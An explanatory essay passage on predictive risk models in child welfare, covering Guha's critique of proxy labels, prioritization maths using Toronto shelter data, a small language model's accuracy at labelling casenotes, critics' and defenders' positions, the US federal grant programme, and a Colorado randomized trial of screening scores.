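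The directive also has no specific test of label validity. Departments must check that their data are relevant, accurate and up to date, but a misleading proxy label could pass that check. The directive applies to federal departments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A child welfare agency in Ontario answers to a provincial ministry, so the directive would not cover its tools.

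### Triage by need and eligibility

In the lecture abstract, Guha proposes that agencies prioritize people's needs and eligibility for services over "speculative risk scoring." An agency that does this still has to decide whom to help first when it cannot help everyone. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two simple ways of deciding.

Suppose an agency has B places for a larger number of people, whom it divides into categories. Under hierarchical prioritization, it serves the highest category first, then the next, until the places run out. Everyone in the category where they run out has the same chance of getting one:

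P = places left / people in the category

Everyone in a higher category gets a place and everyone in a lower category gets nothing. Under weighted prioritization, each category receives a fixed share of the places. If category i has nᵢ people and a share of wᵢ, each person's chance is:

Pᵢ = min(1, wᵢB / nᵢ)

The rules also have different effects when more people need help. Under hierarchical prioritization, each new person in a high category takes a place from the people at the cut-off. Under weighted prioritization with fixed shares, each new person lowers the chances only of others in the same category.

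Each category contains people from different groups, such as refugees and non-refugees. Let G be the share of a group that can expect to receive a place. Moon and Guha measure the gap between two groups in two ways:

Absolute difference = |G₁ − G₂|

Log-ratio difference = ln(G₁ / G₂)

They also add a tiny constant to both rates in the second formula to avoid dividing by zero. In one of their examples, 40 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second receive a place. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the absolute difference stays at 39 points, but the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. An official who looks only at the absolute difference would see no change, although people in the second group are now twice as likely to get help.

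Moon and Guha apply the rules to Toronto shelter data from October 2024, with families taking priority over single adults. When there is housing for 5 percent of the shelter population, or 468 people, strict ranking houses 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of others. The difference is only 1.1 percentage points, but refugees are 26 percent more likely to get housing (the rounded rates give 25 percent). The rule does not use refugee status, and the gap appears because a larger share of the refugees are in families.

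Weighted allocation cuts the gap to 13 percent under an arbitrary split that gives families 70 percent of the places and single adults 30 percent. Giving families all the places would bring back the 26 percent gap. Giving each category places in proportion to its population would give everyone the same chance and remove the gap. The 70/30 split also moves about 140 places from families to single adults. Whether that is an improvement depends on how badly each of them needs housing, which neither measure takes into account.

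The paper also argues that under strict ranking, relative gaps can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. In the shelter example, however, the gap stays at 26 percent once only families are getting housing, because further cuts reduce both groups' rates in the same proportion. The gap could grow without limit only if one group had almost nobody in the top category.

Moon and Guha say they are not trying to delegitimize prioritization, and they acknowledge that a lottery may be unacceptable when some people have much greater needs. Their results also apply to Guha's own proposal, because ranking people by need is still ranking. An agency would have to defend its definition of need and find a valid way to measure it. If it measured need by past spending on services, it would repeat the mistake of the health care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. A hotline screener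 also can't tell from eligibility for help whether a child is in immediate danger, and Guha doesn't explain in his abstract how his form of triage would handle that decision.

### Learning from casenotes

Guha's other alternative is to use casenotes to find out what helps families. He told the University of Toronto that agencies should move from "negative risk assessment to positive strength assessment," and that decades of casenotes hold vast untapped knowledge. On Radical AI, he described software that would nudge caseworkers towards approaches that had worked before, without giving a score. In his group's 2024 study, casenotes were poor at predicting how cases ended, but they might still help a caseworker understand a family.

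The 2026 study by Moon, Tamura and colleagues tested a small part of this idea at the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, which wanted to know why some families stayed in the system so long. Caseworkers there write a service plan with each family that includes activities such as learning to control anger. The researchers asked whether a language model could identify the casenotes that showed work on these activities.

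They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was small enough to run on their own computers, so the families' data stayed private. They chose 100 cases, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths, with 6,031 notes in total. The model summarised each note and answered yes or no. Moon also labelled every note herself and consulted two coauthors from the agency about the ambiguous ones.

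The table shows how well the two sets of labels matched. Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Length of case | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes the model marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.604 | 26.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.550 | 32.4% |
| 233–387 days | 0.402 | 47.0% |
| 388–840 days | 0.470 | 38.2% |

The model generally did worse on longer cases, although its worst results were for the second-longest group. It missed 13 to 15 percent of the relevant notes whatever the length of the case. Some errors occurred because the researchers had removed people's names from the data. When a plan required one parent to do something, the model accepted a note about anyone doing it. It also failed to recognise hospital acronyms and local terms for mental health procedures.

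Other notes were hard for people to label too. Under one plan, the agency would help separated parents work with a mediator, but the caseworker ended up reluctantly mediating between them. The agency coauthors said that managers might not count this as work on the plan, because mediation was not the caseworker's job, but that it could also count as the kind of help caseworkers often give to build trust. The study has no figures for how often two people labelling separately would disagree, so it can't show how much of the low agreement was due to the model.

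The most useful finding for the agency came from the human labels, which showed that in the longest cases the notes had less and less to do with the service plan because new problems had made the plan out of date. A parent might be placed under house arrest, for example, and be unable to visit the child. The agency coauthors suggested that a language model could detect when a case was moving away from its plan and prompt the caseworker to revisit the plan. Such prompts would support a caseworker's judgement without scoring the family, but the study did not test whether they would help caseworkers or families.

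In their slides, Redden and Guha conclude from this work that language models "do not solve this in long, complex cases." That conclusion is too broad for a test of one small model from 2024. Today's much more capable models would probably make fewer mistakes with acronyms and specialist terms. But even a perfect reader could not settle whether the reluctant mediator was carrying out the plan, because that depends on what the agency thinks a caseworker's job is.

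## How Guha's position compares with other critics and with defenders

Guha criticizes risk models while trying to build other tools for the same agencies. Several better-known critics are less willing to build such tools. Defenders of the models reply that agencies were already making bad predictions without them.

### What is wrong with the models

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied the Allegheny tool for her book *Automating Inequality* (2018) and calls its work poverty profiling. A county has detailed records on families who use public benefits, public clinics and publicly funded drug treatment, but no such records on parents who pay for a private therapist or a nanny. Eubanks argues that the model therefore treats being poor as being a bad parent.

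Guha objects mainly to the proxy label, while Eubanks is more worried about the inputs. Fixing one problem would not fix the other. Even if analysts could train a model on actual harm, it would still have little data on better-off families, which would make it hard to identify the dangerous ones.

Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects to the agencies themselves. In *Torn Apart* (2022), she calls child welfare "family policing", argues that it harms Black families most, and wants to abolish it and give families direct help instead. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) summarises the view of critics who see child welfare as a "carceral" system whose supportive side is mostly a veneer. They see risk models as a new way to police Black, Indigenous and poor families. A better label would not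 resolve their objection, since it would only make the policing more accurate.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticize a wider class of systems, which use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and base decisions about them on the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents and chose eight systems as case studies, including Allegheny's. Two of their seven objections are close to Guha's: the recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters, and an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. The others are that the people scored may differ from those in the training data, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that accuracy differs between groups, that people cannot contest their scores, and that people will game the system. The Milwaukee caseworkers who altered CANS scores are an example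 of the last problem. Wang, Kapoor and their co-authors, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, later joined Guha in writing the working paper by Liu and colleagues.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks data scientists check the wrong things. His book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) contrasts "algorithmic formalism", which judges a system by technical measures such as accuracy, with a realism that judges it by what happens when people use it. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, about a summer he spent helping Memphis decide which run-down properties needed investment. His team built a model and a website, but the site soon stopped working because the city couldn't maintain it. The city didn't have the money to repair or demolish the buildings anyway. Guha's Milwaukee fieldwork led him to much the same view of what a tool's formula leaves out.

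### Can better design fix them?

Roberts's answer is no, because she does not want the agencies to exist. Eubanks suggests that designers ask whether the tool gives poor people more control over their lives, and whether the public would tolerate it if it were aimed at people who were not poor. A hotline score that draws on benefit records would probably fail the second test.

Wang and colleagues think the flaws they identify are hard to fix with technology. They would presume any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they argue that these systems "fail on [their] own terms". This claim is easier to test because it is about whether the systems deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise.

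Guha agrees with much of this, but he wants to keep building algorithms. "I'm not against algorithm implementation," he told the University of Toronto. "I just think the current philosophy is wrong." His work is not entirely consistent about how much to change. The 2024 study of discharge records that he co-wrote recommended moving away from predictive algorithms in child welfare, while in his lecture he proposed better targets and tests for them.

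Most of what Guha wants to build does not predict what a family will do, so he can accept nearly all of the case against predictive optimization and still design software that helps caseworkers learn from old casenotes. This does not answer Roberts, because the software would still make the agency better at its job. Guha is closest to Green, who also wants data scientists to keep building tools and to test them in use.

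### Who should decide?

Guha wants practitioners and affected communities to help design and audit tools. Stapleton and colleagues went further and asked such people whether the tools should exist. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, independently of any agency. Most participants were parents affected by the system or people who worked in it, and some were both. Most were Black or Latina women in New York or California. The researchers explained how predictive risk models work, asked about their advantages and drawbacks, and had each participant write at least four ideas for changing the models or the system.

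Most participants opposed the current models because they thought the models made existing problems worse. Many still wanted to use data, but for other purposes:

- to evaluate agencies and the people who work in them
- to advise teachers, doctors and others who must report suspected abuse when a report is not warranted
- to direct resources to families before any maltreatment happens

They also suggested low-tech and no-tech changes, and rules to limit the harm if agencies insisted on using risk models.

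The participants' ideas partly overlap with Guha's 2020 review, which criticized models for almost never including facts about the agency. But the services in his Wisconsin workshops wanted help deciding what to do for a child, while these participants wanted to use data to examine the services. This difference is a good reason not to let an agency choose everyone who is consulted.

The workshops can't show what most affected families think. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and through a parents' organisation that trains advocates, and they spoke to very few people who had been in foster care as children. A child in danger may not want the same thing as a parent under investigation. The researchers' explanation of the models probably did not create the opposition, though, because surveys before and after the workshops found no significant change in participants' views.

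Outsiders often help to stop a government system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 cases in which governments had paused or cancelled automated systems in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. Joanna Redden, Guha's coauthor on the CELCIS slides, led the study. Her team asked experts and searched public documents between February and September 2020.

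| Factor in the decision | Number of the 61 systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted the system's effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

The factors overlap, so the column adds up to more than 61. Governments cancelled 31 of the systems only after putting them into use, and 18 of those cancellations followed a government review or legal challenge. This supports Guha's call for checkpoints before deployment.

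The study has less evidence on child welfare, with only five cases, than on policing and law, with 32. It also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems governments kept. Searching public sources probably overstates the role of protest and the press, since quiet cancellations are harder to find. Redden and colleagues say they do not want to discourage innovation, and they accept that better use of data can improve public services.

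### The case for the models

Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology and Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill led the work on Allegheny's tool. Their case begins with the weaknesses of unaided judgement. A screener who dismisses a call is already making a prediction, with a few minutes to read years of records about several people. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, said in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*: "The gut isn't just that good at this." Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculate from California data that most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that was not investigated.

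Defenders can make the same argument about bias. If agency records reflect prejudice, it came from the people who made them, and removing the model leaves those people in charge. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied how the Allegheny tool affected racial disparities. According to Grimon and Mills, a 2024 version of the paper found that disparities in the agency's interventions fell, though the effect on children's welfare was less clear. They describe the method as similar to a before-and-after comparison, which makes it hard to rule out other changes in the county as the cause.

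The US Administration for Children and Families (ACF) makes the same case to the states. In its March 2026 brief, ACF argues that the questionnaires most agencies use are slow to complete and have "minimal predictive accuracy". Guha's group found something similar when it tested two common questionnaires in 2024. ACF concludes that agencies should replace such questionnaires with models that use existing records, which it considers more accurate and consistent and much less work, but Guha doubts those records as well as the questionnaires.

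### The federal programme

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025), that directed the government to expand states' use of predictive analytics. The order mentions recruiting foster parents, matching them with children and deciding where to spend federal money, but not hotline calls. Guha's 2020 review had found that such matching was neglected.

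ACF's plans soon went beyond matching. In December 2025, it held a discussion with 21 state and local agencies, only four of which were in states where counties used risk models, according to StateScoop. The brief that followed in March recommends the models for hotline screening and for supervising investigations. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reported that ACF also expects the models to identify low-risk families who don't need to be in the system.

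ACF (2026) announced $6 million in grants in May. The recipients are Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). Each receives about $600,000 for a three-year pilot that was due to start on 30 September 2026, so evidence about children's safety is probably years away. Some pilots will score hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork. ACF's head, Alex Adams, told StateScoop that all the pilots "focus on decision support, not decision making" (*ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*). States without a grant can also ask the federal government to pay half of certain costs.

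Guha would recognise some of the conditions in ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). Grantees must monitor their models, consider when workers may override them, and involve families in design and oversight. But they must also "design, implement, and test" predictive analytics. Families who join after the award can therefore influence how an agency uses predictions, but will find it hard to argue that it shouldn't use them.

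The notice also bars grantees, as far as the law allows, from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research. This might discourage an agency from checking whether its scores are less valid for Black children, which is one of the most important doubts about the Allegheny tool. The ban also fits badly with ACF's argument that these models can reduce disparities.

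### A randomized trial in Colorado

The best evidence for the defenders is the trial by Grimon and Mills in a large Colorado county. Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly divided families into two groups. The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in one group, but no scores for the other. A family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

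Vaithianathan and colleagues built the model, a logistic regression trained on about 500,000 past records of reported children. It predicted removal to foster care within two years, the kind of proxy label Guha criticizes. Most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection, and it did not use the new allegation. Workers did not have to consult the model, but they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available.

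Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from across the state. The table covers the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year and counts visits starting 30 days after the report. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without scores | Change with scores (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 21.0 | −6.0 (−10.7 to −1.3) |
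| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 66.0 | −10 (−21 to +1) |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 16.8 | −2.0 (−6.3 to +2.3) |
| Assault or self-harm | 2.0 | −0.7 (−1.6 to +0.2) |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.3 | −0.1 (−1.0 to +0.7) |

Injury visits fell by 29 percent, but the true reduction could plausibly range from about 6 to 51 percent. The trial was too small to show whether diagnosed maltreatment fell. The share of children whose hospital records were among the most extreme 1 percent fell by about two thirds. Visits for cancer and COVID did not change, which suggests that families in the scored group were not simply avoiding hospitals.

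The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better which families to investigate. When teams had seen scores, the children they decided not to investigate had fewer harm-related hospital visits afterwards, though this result is only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries on more of the children they visited. Judging from the meeting notes, this may be because workers with a summary of the family's history in front of them talked more about who had custody and what was new in the allegation. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that workers would have thought about family history after seeing any number on the screen.

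When teams in the trial could not see the risk scores, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than other children with similar scores. When teams could see the scores, this gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some groups, so a gap that large may partly be due to chance. Showing the scores also reduced differences in hospital harm between racial, ethnic, sex and income groups by an estimated 50 to 80 percent. None of these reductions is statistically significant on its own, but a joint test strongly rejects the hypothesis that none of the gaps changed.

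There are other reasons for caution. The county is 92 percent white and richer than average, and its teams had to agree unanimously. The researchers added detailed plans for the hospital outcomes to the AEA RCT Registry in September 2022, after the trial had ended, and they had just received the codebooks for the data. They limited the hospital analysis to the first year's children, which they had not planned to do, though the main results hold for the full sample. The trial was also part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a team with no connection to the developers should repeat the trial elsewhere.

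A second trial, in Northampton, Pennsylvania, also supports using a model to manage cases. Jason Baron of Duke University told StateScoop that doing so there led to fewer new reports about the children. New reports are a weaker measure than injuries, because they depend on who decides to call the hotline.

### Which of Guha's claims the trial challenges

Guha said in 2022 that government algorithms neither raise efficiency nor cut costs. In Colorado, the teams got better results from the same number of investigations, which is a gain in efficiency. The evidence on costs is weaker. The tool cost $250,000 to develop and $15,000 a year to maintain, and Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public $1.25 million. They assume that about 20 children escaped maltreatment, and they use a published estimate of the lifetime cost of maltreatment. They did not find lower spending in the agency's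 accounts. The tool also did not clearly save time in meetings, although ACF claims that such models can.

The trial also weakens the argument from proxy labels, because it suggests that a flawed label can still produce a useful score. As in Allegheny, the scores predicted hospital visits for harm, and showing them to workers seems to have protected children. Guha's statement that prediction without attention to intervention "becomes punishment" does not fit this county either, since workers who saw the scores investigated fewer low-scoring Black children.

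The trial's results are harder for other critics to explain than for Guha. Green asks for this kind of test, and the tool passed it, although Grimon and Mills cite online experiments by Green and a colleague in which people overrode scores in ways that raised concerns about race and income. The trial is also a counterexample to the view that these systems always fail to meet their own goals. The finding that better-targeted investigations probably reduced injuries challenges Roberts's position, though she could reply that the trial didn't compare an investigation with giving the family money or housing.

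Guha's case for discretion is stronger. Grimon and Mills estimate that if the county had simply investigated the highest scorers, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, and they found no sign that this would have reduced harm to those groups. The workers had also helped design the tool and knew what it left out, as Guha recommends.

It is still unclear whether Guha is right about feedback, because the model was trained on records made between 2010 and 2014 and the trial was too short to show what happens when an agency retrains a model on decisions its scores have influenced. The researchers did not ask families whether they wanted the tool. They also tested the risk score only against having no score, so the trial can't show whether the casenote software Guha prefers would have protected more children.
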